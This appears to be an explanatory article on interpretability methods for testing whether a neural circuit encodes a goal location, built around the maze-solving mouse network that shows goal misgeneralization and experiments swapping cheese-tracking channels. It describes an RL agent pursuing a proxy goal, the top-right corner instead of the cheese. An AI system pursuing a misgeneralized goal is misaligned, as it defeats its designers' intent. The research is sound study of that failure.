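# Testing by Intervention Whether a Neural Circuit Represents a Goal Location

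## The maze network and how it behaves

A neural circuit represents a goal location if its activity stands for the place an agent is heading to. To test for this, researchers intervene by changing the suspected circuit's activity while the agent is running and checking whether the agent heads somewhere else. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, and neuroscientists use similar methods on animal brains.

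The best-known artificial case is a program that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the program for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later studied its internal workings in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

### The game and the training

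The program is a policy network, a neural network that takes an agent's observations as input and outputs a probability for each action. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm lets the agent act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network so that actions leading to reward become more probable. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for what training tries to maximise, the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. For the maze agent, γ was 0.999 and the only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. A cheese n steps away therefore has a value of roughly 10 × 0.999ⁿ, which depends only on the number of steps.

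The maze comes from Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which a mouse must find the only piece of cheese in a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Smaller mazes are padded with wall to fill a 25×25 grid. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put.

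In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues restricted it to the top-right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea behind this to Evan Hubinger's 2019 proposal to build a navigation task in which a location can stand in for the real source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n×n region. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on the n = 5 network, called "the maze network" from here on.

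### Inside the network

The input is a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an image, and they change from image to image. The network has no memory, so its output at each step depends only on the current image.

Most of the processing happens in 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results form a grid of activations, called a channel, whose positions correspond to positions in the picture. If a channel responds to cheese, moving the cheese to the left moves the channel's high values to the left. Each layer has many channels, each with its own weights.

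The design is a standard one known as Impala. As Trumpp and colleagues describe it, three large blocks follow one another, and each contains the same parts:

- one convolutional layer;
- a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so halves the height and width of the grid;
- two residual blocks, each with two more convolutional layers.

That makes five convolutional layers per large block and fifteen in all. Between layers, the network applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, F(x), to give x + F(x), so information from earlier layers can pass through the block unchanged.

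Mini and colleagues intervened on the output of the first residual block in the second large block, about halfway through the network. By then, two pooling steps have shrunk the grid from 64×64 to 16×16. The layer has 128 channels, giving 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations, and includes the eleven cheese-tracking channels that most of the later experiments rely on. The 16×16 grid does not line up with the game's 25×25 squares, as Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), members of the same team, noted in an earlier forum post with the same title as the paper. Each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares wide, which limits how precisely anyone can target an edit.

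Up to this layer, information spreads only a short way at each step, because each window covers a small neighbourhood. After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one long list, and fully connected layers combine information from the whole list. From the result, the network computes the action probabilities (the "actor") and an estimate of the reward still to come (the "critic"). The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate, but the network does not use it to choose moves.

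### Goal misgeneralization

In training, the mouse learns to reach the cheese in almost every episode. When the cheese is placed anywhere in the maze, the same network sometimes sends the mouse to the cheese and sometimes past the turning for the cheese, towards the top-right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (Betley, 2023) reports that the mouse very occasionally gets stuck somewhere else. In one maze that Turner and colleagues examined closely, it settles well below the corner. They had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions to the explanation that the mouse has two goals, the cheese and the corner, but later decided that this explanation was too simple.

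Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, a term they took from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent misgeneralizes its goal when, in conditions unlike those of its training, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The maze mouse still navigates well to the corner, whereas a mouse that ran into walls in unfamiliar mazes would show a loss of capability. The intended objective is the reward used in training, and the behavioural objective is the one the agent appears to pursue.

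Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally. For a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did, p_agt(τ) is its probability averaged over many possible goals, assuming the agent pursues one of them. p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over many fixed rules of the form "on observing this, do that". A policy misgeneralizes its goal if reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). They tested this on a 20×20 grid, where the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.07 for the paths of a policy that got lost. But they had constructed those paths by hand to fit the categories, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition also concerns only behavior, so a policy can satisfy it whatever its circuits look like.

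The failure arises because the cheese was always near the corner in training, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned nearly the same reward and the network did not have to learn the first. More varied training data helps, but how much variation is needed differs between games. In CoinRun, a Procgen game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues got a robust agent by scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level. In the maze, performance improved as the cheese region grew, but the agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. The networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The n = 5 network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner,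 which makes it a good subject for studying what determines which one it does.

### What predicts the choice

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. They sampled 10,000 random mazes, ran the network once in each, and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the top-right 5×5 region. This left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

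They then tried to improve on the baseline with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a case and converts the sum into a probability. They began with eleven features: straight-line distance and path length for each of five pairs of landmarks, plus a measure of the cheese's position in the grid. Six of these features beat the baseline on their own. Each of the six involves the distance from the cheese to something else, and the mouse is less likely to take the cheese when that distance is greater.

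The six features are strongly correlated, so a regression can give them almost arbitrary weights, even ones with the wrong sign. The variance inflation factor measures how much the overlap between features increases the uncertainty about a weight. Values above 4 are a warning sign, and the six features scored between 5 and 108. Mini and colleagues therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the features whose weights never changed sign. Three features remained: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The same conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes.

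| Features in the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line, alone | 77.3% |
| All three stable features | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |
| All six correlated features | 84.1% |

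An accuracy of 82.4% is well above the baseline, and it establishes that the layout of the maze systematically affects where the mouse goes. Part of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, since the network outputs probabilities and each maze had a single run.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three features than for others. Distance from cheese to corner matters most, and removing it causes a drop of six and a half points. Team member Monte MacDiarmid, commenting on the team's statistics, described the same pattern over 10,000 mazes: the mouse always found cheese in the top-right 5×5 patch, and its success fell off unevenly as the cheese moved away. He added that this pattern is not direct evidence of causation.

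The two distances from the decision square are almost interchangeable in the regression, and removing either one worsens the result by less than a point. There is better evidence that the step count matters. Mini and colleagues compared mazes in which the path from the decision square to the cheese differed in length while both straight-line distances stayed the same. The network was far less likely to send the mouse towards the cheese when the path was longer. They measured this from the network's action probabilities at every free square, so the effect is not just due to a longer walk giving the mouse more chances to stray.

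The effect of straight-line distance is the more interesting claim, because only the number of steps would matter to an agent that simply maximised discounted reward. If the claim is right, cheese that looks close in the picture attracts the mouse even when the walk is long. Mini and colleagues suspect the effect is real but are more cautious about it. Their check on the networks trained with other cheese regions supports that caution. The weights for the other two features were negative in all thirteen networks they compared, but the weight for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

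### What behaviour leaves open

This behaviour does not establish what the network represents, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues give an example from CoinRun, where an agent that runs to the right-hand end of every level might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall there. The two objectives are indistinguishable in ordinary levels. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, which favours "move right". Yet the critic gave its highest value estimates just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though they share the same convolutional layers.

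A well-designed level can sometimes distinguish between two possible destinations, as it did there, but it cannot show how the network encodes a destination, or whether it encodes one at all. A mouse that heads for nearby cheese and otherwise for the corner might have a circuit that holds the cheese's position, which later layers turn into a route. It might equally have several circuits that each promote a particular move, with the most strongly active one determining the move and none of them representing a place. Betley found components of the second kind in the last convolutional layer of the maze network. When one channel there is strongly active, the mouse nearly always goes up, which in mazes like the training ones is also the way to the cheese. In 1,000 large mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. The network may well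 contain circuits of both kinds at different depths, and the regression would look the same either way. The regression also could not settle whether a circuit that tracks the cheese is part of a goal or only records an object's location, a dispute that began in the comments under the forum post.

To get further, researchers have to read or change the activations themselves. Six terms cover most of what they do:

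- A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as the position of the cheese, from a network's activations.
- In activation patching, the experimenter replaces activations during one run with those recorded on another input.
- Resampling is activation patching in which the other input is drawn at random, sometimes with one feature held fixed, as when a random second maze (the donor maze) has its cheese in the same place as the first.
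- In a direct edit, the experimenter sets an activation to a chosen value.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero.
- A steering vector is a difference between the activations on two inputs, say a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, which the experimenter adds to or subtracts from the activations in later runs.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than this list does. Turner and colleagues first called all their edits "patches", but later corrected this to "modification" because many of the edits did not copy activations wholesale from another run.

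## What an intervention must show

The claim that a circuit represents the goal's location combines several claims, each of which needs its own test. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the goal's location from the circuit | Probe | The probe finds the goal in new inputs |
| The network uses the circuit | Ablation, or activation patching from any input | Behaviour changes |
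| The circuit acts through the goal's location alone (specificity) | Resampling from inputs with the same goal location | Behaviour stays the same |
| Changing the circuit sends the agent to the predicted place | Activation patching from inputs with another goal location, or a direct edit | The agent behaves as if the goal had moved there |

The claim that information can be decoded from a network is the weakest, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its behavior. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, but a probe could still read the gender from the neuron.

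If ablating a circuit changes behaviour, the circuit affects behaviour, but the ablation does not establish what the circuit does. Removing a wall detector, for example, would also disturb a mouse's route. Specificity is a stricter claim, but a circuit with no effect on behaviour passes the specificity test trivially, because replacing its activity would change nothing. The test is therefore informative only if another experiment has shown that the circuit affects behaviour.

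*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a similar set of conditions, drawn from philosophy, for when part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The last claim in the table bears on the third condition. If an experimenter makes the circuit stand for an empty square and the mouse walks there, the circuit has misrepresented the cheese's location, which causes the mouse's mistake. Even then, the circuit might encode a belief about where an object is rather than a goal, and none of these tests distinguishes the two.

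### The hypothesis in symbols

Let x be an input, g(x) the goal's location in it, and Z(x) the suspected circuit's activations on it. The network gives action a the probability π(a | x). If the experimenter replaces the circuit's activations with z and lets the rest of the network run on x, the probability becomes π(a | x; Z ← z). The input that supplies z is called the donor.

The hypothesis is that the circuit's activations depend only on the goal's location, so that Z(x) = f(g(x)) for some function f. Researchers test two predictions about a donor x′:

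- Same goal: if g(x′) = g(x), then π(a | x; Z ← Z(x′)) = π(a | x) for every action a.
- Other goal: if g(x′) = g′, then π(a | x; Z ← Z(x′)) = π(a | y) for every action a, where y is the input x with the goal moved to g′ and everything else left alone.

Mini and colleagues put the same two predictions in words for the cheese-tracking channels of the maze network.

The same-goal prediction follows from the hypothesis. If the two goals are in the same place, then Z(x′) = f(g(x′)) = f(g(x)) = Z(x), so the swap replaces each activation with an equal one. In a real network the activations are never exactly equal, so researchers test a looser version, in which they may vary with things other than the goal's location as long as this barely changes the action probabilities.

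The other-goal prediction also assumes that the goal's location affects the output only through Z. If a second circuit also tracks the cheese, then after the swap Z holds the new location while the second circuit still holds the old one, and the mouse may go to either location or neither. A weak result could therefore mean either that Z does not represent the goal's location or that Z is one of several circuits that do.

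A circuit can satisfy the same-goal prediction without representing the cheese's full location, because f can discard information. For example, a circuit that records only the cheese's straight-line distance from the top-right corner would pass the test, since in mazes of equal size that distance depends only on where the cheese is. This alternative is serious because the same distance was the best of the three stable predictors of whether the mouse takes the cheese. To rule it out, an experimenter can use a donor whose cheese is somewhere else but equally far from the corner. The swap should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved if the circuit holds the location, and should do nothing if it holds only the distance.

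### A change and a predicted change

Almost any large disturbance to a network changes its output, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence about what a circuit represents. A change in the predicted direction is better evidence, especially if many other outcomes were possible. At a decision square, the mouse can usually go back, towards the cheese, or towards the corner. If a disturbance makes it abandon the corner route and choose randomly between the other two, it will turn towards the cheese half the time.

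In the maze network, swaps from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at a decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place. This difference is good evidence that these channels depend on the cheese's position. But these percentages don't measure whether the new action was the right one for the new cheese position.

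The fairest comparison for an intervention is the network's behaviour when the experimenter really moves the goal, which is the term π(a | y) in the other-goal prediction. The maze mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner. If a swap "moves" the cheese to such a place and the mouse ignores it, the prediction has succeeded, even though the mouse did not go to the location the circuit indicated.

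### A corridor example

Suppose an agent is at cell 3 of a corridor of twelve cells, numbered from left to right, and its goal is at cell 7. An experimenter finds a unit whose value changes when the goal moves. The unit might hold the goal's cell, 7, and the agent would move towards that cell. Or it might hold the offset from the agent to the goal, +4, and the agent would move right when the value is positive and left when it is negative. In ordinary runs, the agent would behave the same way in either case.

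The table gives the agent's first move after the experimenter copies the unit's value from various donors.

| Donor | Value of A | Value of B | Move if the unit is A | Move if the unit is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary run) | 7 | +4 | Right | Right |
| Goal at 7, agent at 9 | 7 | −2 | Right | Left |
| Goal at 2, agent at 3 | 2 | −1 | Left | Left |
| Goal at 2, agent at 1 | 2 | +1 | Left | Right |

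In the original run, the agent is in cell 3 and the goal is in cell 7. The same-goal test uses a donor run with the goal still in cell 7 but the agent in cell 9. Swapping in unit A's activity from this donor changes nothing, but swapping in unit B's reverses the agent, so B fails the test. A donor with the goal in cell 2 and the agent in cell 3 cannot distinguish the units, because the agent is in the same cell as in the original run and swapping either unit reverses it. Moving the donor's agent to cell 1 distinguishes them again.

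Unit B still represents the goal's position relative to the agent, and it would pass a test in which donors shared that offset instead of the goal's cell. But it does not fit the hypothesis that the unit depends only on the goal's cell.

The moves after the first also provide evidence. Suppose the donor has its goal at cell 5 and its agent at cell 4, so that A is 5 and B is +1. After either swap, the agent's first move is still to the right. But if the experimenter holds the swapped value in place for the whole run, an agent controlled by A stops at cell 5, while one controlled by B keeps walking to the end of the corridor.

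Ruling out other explanations requires other donors. Suppose a wall blocks the corridor at cell 8, just behind the goal, and unit C holds the last open cell before the wall, which is 7, the same value as A's. A donor with the goal still at 7 and the wall moved to cell 10 leaves A at 7 but gives C the value 9, so swapping C would send the agent toward the wall's new position. Unit D might hold the distance to the goal, 4. A donor with the goal at 7 and the agent at 11 also gives a distance of 4, so swapping D would change nothing and D would pass the test by luck. With the agent at 9, the distance is 2, and the swap could have an effect. Researchers therefore draw many donors at random while holding the goal fixed, instead of relying on one.

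### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends the same-goal test to hypotheses about a whole network. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, and Mini and colleagues took the idea of resampling from that work. The researcher begins by drawing two diagrams, one of the network's actual computation and one of the simpler features that it supposedly computes, and states which part of the network corresponds to which feature. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

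1. It picks a reference input at random.
2. For each part that corresponds to a feature, it draws another input with the same value of that feature and uses it to compute the part. It then repeats the procedure for whatever feeds into that part.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, it uses activations from an input drawn without any restriction.
4. It averages the network's performance over many such runs and compares it with the performance of the unaltered network.

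If the hypothesis is right, swapping activations between inputs that it treats as equivalent should not worsen the network's performance. For example, if one part of a network computes only whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable.

Redwood Research chose to resample activations rather than set them to zero because researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the input. That doesn't mean the network would work equally well without them, since later layers may depend on their usual size and spread. Resampling preserves both and breaks only the link to the current input.

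The method can expose explanations that are too simple. Redwood Research applied it to induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, they predict "B" after a later "A". The simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of a small model's performance, but adding further pathways to the hypothesis raised this to 86%. The researchers also tested a broad hypothesis about a network that checks whether brackets balance. It recovered 88% of the network's performance when they added detail about one mechanism, 84% when they added detail about another, and 72% when they added both.

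A hypothesis can score high and still be wrong. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot distinguish them. For example, if the wall always stood right behind the goal, no choice of donor could separate units A and C. The method also needs donors that share exactly the right feature, and the data may contain none. Errors can also cancel out. A network may contain one circuit that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it would give wrong answers. On data where the rule works, a hypothesis that omits the second circuit can score higher than it should.

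Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave behaviour intact, so it also doesn't test whether a new goal location in a goal circuit leads to the predicted new behaviour.

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, still considered it the most reasonable way to measure how much an explanation explains, but the team gave up interpretability research partly because of the low scores. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. His doubt was about complete explanations of a behaviour, which require much more than a claim about what information one circuit carries.

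### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction covers the other-goal prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for interpretability. Its basic operation is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In a neural network, this is called activation patching. The researcher performs the same intervention on the hypothesised algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's.

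An algorithm for the corridor has two variables, the goal's cell G and the agent's cell P. It moves the agent right if G − P is positive and left if it is negative. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, a researcher sets G to its value in the donor run and works out the algorithm's move, then swaps the matching activations from the donor run into the network and observes the agent's move. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two moves agree.

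Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω turns i into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

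The translation is necessary because networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose the corridor agent has a unit U that holds G + P and a unit V that holds G − P. With the goal at 7 and the agent at 3, U is 10 and V is 4. Neither unit alone holds the goal's cell, which is half their sum, (10 + 4)/2 = 7. To move the goal to cell 1 without changing the agent's position, the experimenter must set U to 4 and V to −2 together. Swapping U or V alone would wrongly suggest that the network has no separate record of the goal.

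Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which this mattered. It had to decide whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind, with identical objects in both pairs or different objects in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not match these intermediate answers to any sets of neurons, but they found them after rotating the space of activations, that is, choosing new axes made from combinations of neurons. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the axes until swaps along them have the effects expected under the algorithm.

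### When the translation does the work

A search for the right axes creates a new risk: a flexible enough translation can make any hypothesis fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
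- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces distinct activations, an unrestricted translation can recover the input from them and select whatever activations lead to the output the algorithm requires. The translation then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

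The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that one person gives something to another and must name the recipient. Using a non-linear translation, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random, untrained weights, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. With linear translations, which can only rotate the axes, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. That seems to favour linear translations, but the researchers could not formally justify preferring them. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a non-linear search can find a match even in an untrained network, while a linear search would miss information that some networks may store non-linearly.

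Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. In their view, a match under any translation gives the researcher control over the network in principle, and they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But the match need not explain anything, because a good explanation also predicts what the network will do on inputs not used to find the translation. The experiments of Sutter and colleagues support this requirement, since the non-linear translation failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

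The finding about cheese-tracking channels is less exposed to this problem than most. The channels are already laid out like the picture, so the researchers did not have to train a decoder to map activations to places. They did choose which channels to swap, but testing on new mazes is a fair check of that choice.

Restricting the search to linear translations does not entirely remove the danger. *Parasite Features* describes how to combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates inputs by some feature and one that pushes the output a certain way. Sutter and colleagues used such a pairing to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that no competent language model follows. A goal circuit could in principle be the same kind of illusion, if a direction that varies with the cheese's position were combined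 with one that turns the mouse left.

In a less contrived case, Sutter and colleagues studied two-digit addition in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found a pair of directions that seemed to hold the "carry the one" step, since swaps along them changed the tens digit as expected. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%, so the model apparently did not need those directions to add. Ablation is therefore a useful check on a successful swap, but a small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component.

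Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described illusions in which a swap works by activating a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with directions that have no effect on later layers, so an intervention that changes those directions is not necessarily misleading.

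### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed translation, more than one circuit may fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output is still right. A and B each pass this test alone. These two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them. Intervening on single units gives more evidence. Setting A to zero in the full network leaves the output unchanged, which the circuit containing both units can predict but the circuit containing only A cannot.

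Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a trained network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then used interchange interventions to test just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches with parts of the network, including some for each algorithm.

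The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and shrank when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four. These were toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. One response they consider is to require only that an explanation predict behaviour and allow control, in which case several can be acceptable at once. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for each part an explanation leaves out.

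The evidence needed about a goal circuit depends on what is being claimed. A particular circuit can carry the cheese's location, and changing it can redirect the mouse, even if other circuits do the same. Claiming that it is the only such circuit, or that it computes the location in one particular way, requires much more evidence. Redundancy can also hide a circuit from the experimenter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that when either of two parallel pathways is enough on its own, corrupting one component at a time misses both, while restoring one component at a time in an already corrupted run finds them.

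Recent work on larger models suggests that the problem is real but varies in extent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that equally defensible choices of method produced different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

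## Swapping activations between mazes

Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels by looking at pictures of the network's activations, using a tool they had built that redraws them as the user edits a maze. An early experiment with a steering vector had led them to a group of channels that respond to the cheese. Peli Grietzer looked through that group and noticed channel 55, which has positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse was slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

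Grietzer and Alexander Turner then inspected all 128 channels in the layer and picked out by eye eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese: numbers 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Scoring each channel by how much it changes when only the cheese moves would have made the selection repeatable, and might have added or dropped a few borderline channels.

### Why tracking alone is weak evidence

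Convolutional channels keep the layout of the picture, so if a channel responds to cheese, the location of its activation will move with the cheese. This would be true even of a channel that later layers don't use, or of an untrained channel whose random weights happened to respond to yellow pixels. It is also true of channels that respond to things that are not goals. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) found features for walls and pathways in a network trained on mazes, and a wall feature in a convolutional channel tracks the positions of the walls just as channel 55 tracks the position of the cheese.

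The pictures therefore show that the eleven channels respond selectively to cheese, but they don't show whether the network uses that response or whether it also uses other information in those channels.

These channels also contain a good deal of other information, because halfway through the network the cheese has affected only nearby activations. Mini and colleagues calculated that an object in the top-left corner of the picture can affect 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the middle can affect 100. The other 156 to 231 activations contain no information about the cheese. They depend on the walls and, where it is close enough, the mouse.

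The hypothesis can therefore hold only in its looser version, in which these background values have little effect on what the mouse does. There is some reason to expect this, because the background values in channel 55 are mostly negative, and the ReLU at the start of the next residual block sets negative values to zero. But the block's addition step also carries the original values forward unchanged to the third large block of the network. Whether they matter there has to be tested.

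### The procedure

To answer it, the researchers used resampling, the kind of swap on which causal scrubbing relies. It works as follows:

1. Take a target maze, place the mouse on each free square in turn, and record the network's action probabilities. These are the base probabilities.
2. Generate a donor maze at random. In the same-cheese condition, its cheese is at the same place in the picture as the target's. In the random-cheese condition, its cheese can be anywhere.
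3. Run the network on the donor maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
4. Place the mouse on each free square of the target maze again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values, leave the other 117 channels alone, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the resulting action probabilities with the base probabilities.

Even in the same-cheese condition, the two mazes have different walls. The stored activations come from a single run with the donor's mouse in one place, while the target's mouse visits every square, so a channel that depended on the mouse's position would also carry wrong information into the target. The mazes can also differ in size, which usually moves the top-right corner in the picture. A circuit that recorded only the distance from the cheese to that corner would then often fail the test, though it would pass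 if every maze were the same size.

In the forum post, a single donor supplies all eleven channels, whereas the procedure in the paper generates a donor for each channel. The results are identical, so one description is presumably imprecise. Redwood Research consider both versions reasonable for the parts of a network that a hypothesis treats as unimportant, but drawing the parts separately tests a more specific hypothesis because it allows more swaps. For the maze network, separate donors would make the same-cheese test stricter, since the channels would come from mazes with different walls. In the random-cheese condition, the channels would indicate up to eleven different cheese locations, which would scramble the signal instead of moving it.

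As a control, Mini and colleagues repeated the swaps with eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117. The cheese was the only source of reward in training, so perhaps most of the 128 channels depend on its location, not just the eleven they had chosen.

### Results

They reported two measures. The first is how often a swap changes the most likely action at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, this happened in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different location and 11% when it was in the same one. If each maze supplied one case, the margins of error are about seven and four percentage points, respectively, so chance does not explain the gap.

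The second measure is the average change in action probabilities over all free squares, for the first 30 mazes in the game's numbering. The table gives the results and a smaller comparison of two single channels from the forum post. The last column is the random-cheese value minus the same-cheese value.

| Channels swapped | Same cheese location | Random cheese location | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
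| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% | +0.38 |
| 11 randomly chosen others | 0.60% | 0.54% | −0.06 |
| Channel 55 (cheese-tracking) | 0.18% | 0.31% | +0.13 |
| Channel 52 (randomly chosen) | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.00 |

The contrasts are more informative than the raw values. A raw value depends on at least three things: how heavily later layers rely on the swapped channels, how badly the donor's values fit the rest of the network's activity, and whether the channels carry the cheese's location. The first two affect both conditions about equally, so subtracting one condition from the other largely removes them. The control contrast of −0.06 points supports this, because it gives no sign that random-cheese donors are more disruptive in general. For the cheese-tracking channels, moving the donor's cheese makes a difference of 0.38 points.

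Greater influence on behaviour would not by itself produce this contrast. If the chosen channels merely had more influence than others, both of their values should exceed the control values by about the same factor. Their same-cheese value is 1.47 times the control's (0.88% against 0.60%). Multiplying the control's random-cheese value by 1.47 gives 0.79%, well short of the 1.26% that the researchers measured.

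We can also calculate how much of a random-cheese swap's effect disappears when the cheese stays in the same place. At the decision square, this is 1 − 11/40, or about 73%. On the average measure it is only 1 − 0.88/1.26, or about 30%, and for the control channels it is −11%. Redwood Research rescale their results similarly, setting the unaltered network's performance to 100% and its performance with shuffled answers to 0%. They warn that such a percentage can fall below zero or exceed 100%, and that it means little as a fraction. One member of the team later admitted being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores, though a result near 95% would have made it easier to call an explanation basically correct. By that informal standard, neither 73% nor 30% is enough to claim that these channels act only through the cheese's location.

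### Why same-cheese swaps still disturb the mouse

Same-cheese swaps should have barely changed the action probabilities, but they changed them by 0.88%, more than the 0.60% for channels the researchers had no hypothesis about. Turner thought the results were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

The pictures in the forum post give a more favourable impression because they show a maze where the difference between the two conditions is much larger than usual. With the same cheese location, the average change in this maze is 0.2%, less than a quarter of the average over 30 mazes, though Mini and colleagues note that another swap in the maze gave a higher number. With a different cheese location, the change was 1.3%, close to the general average.

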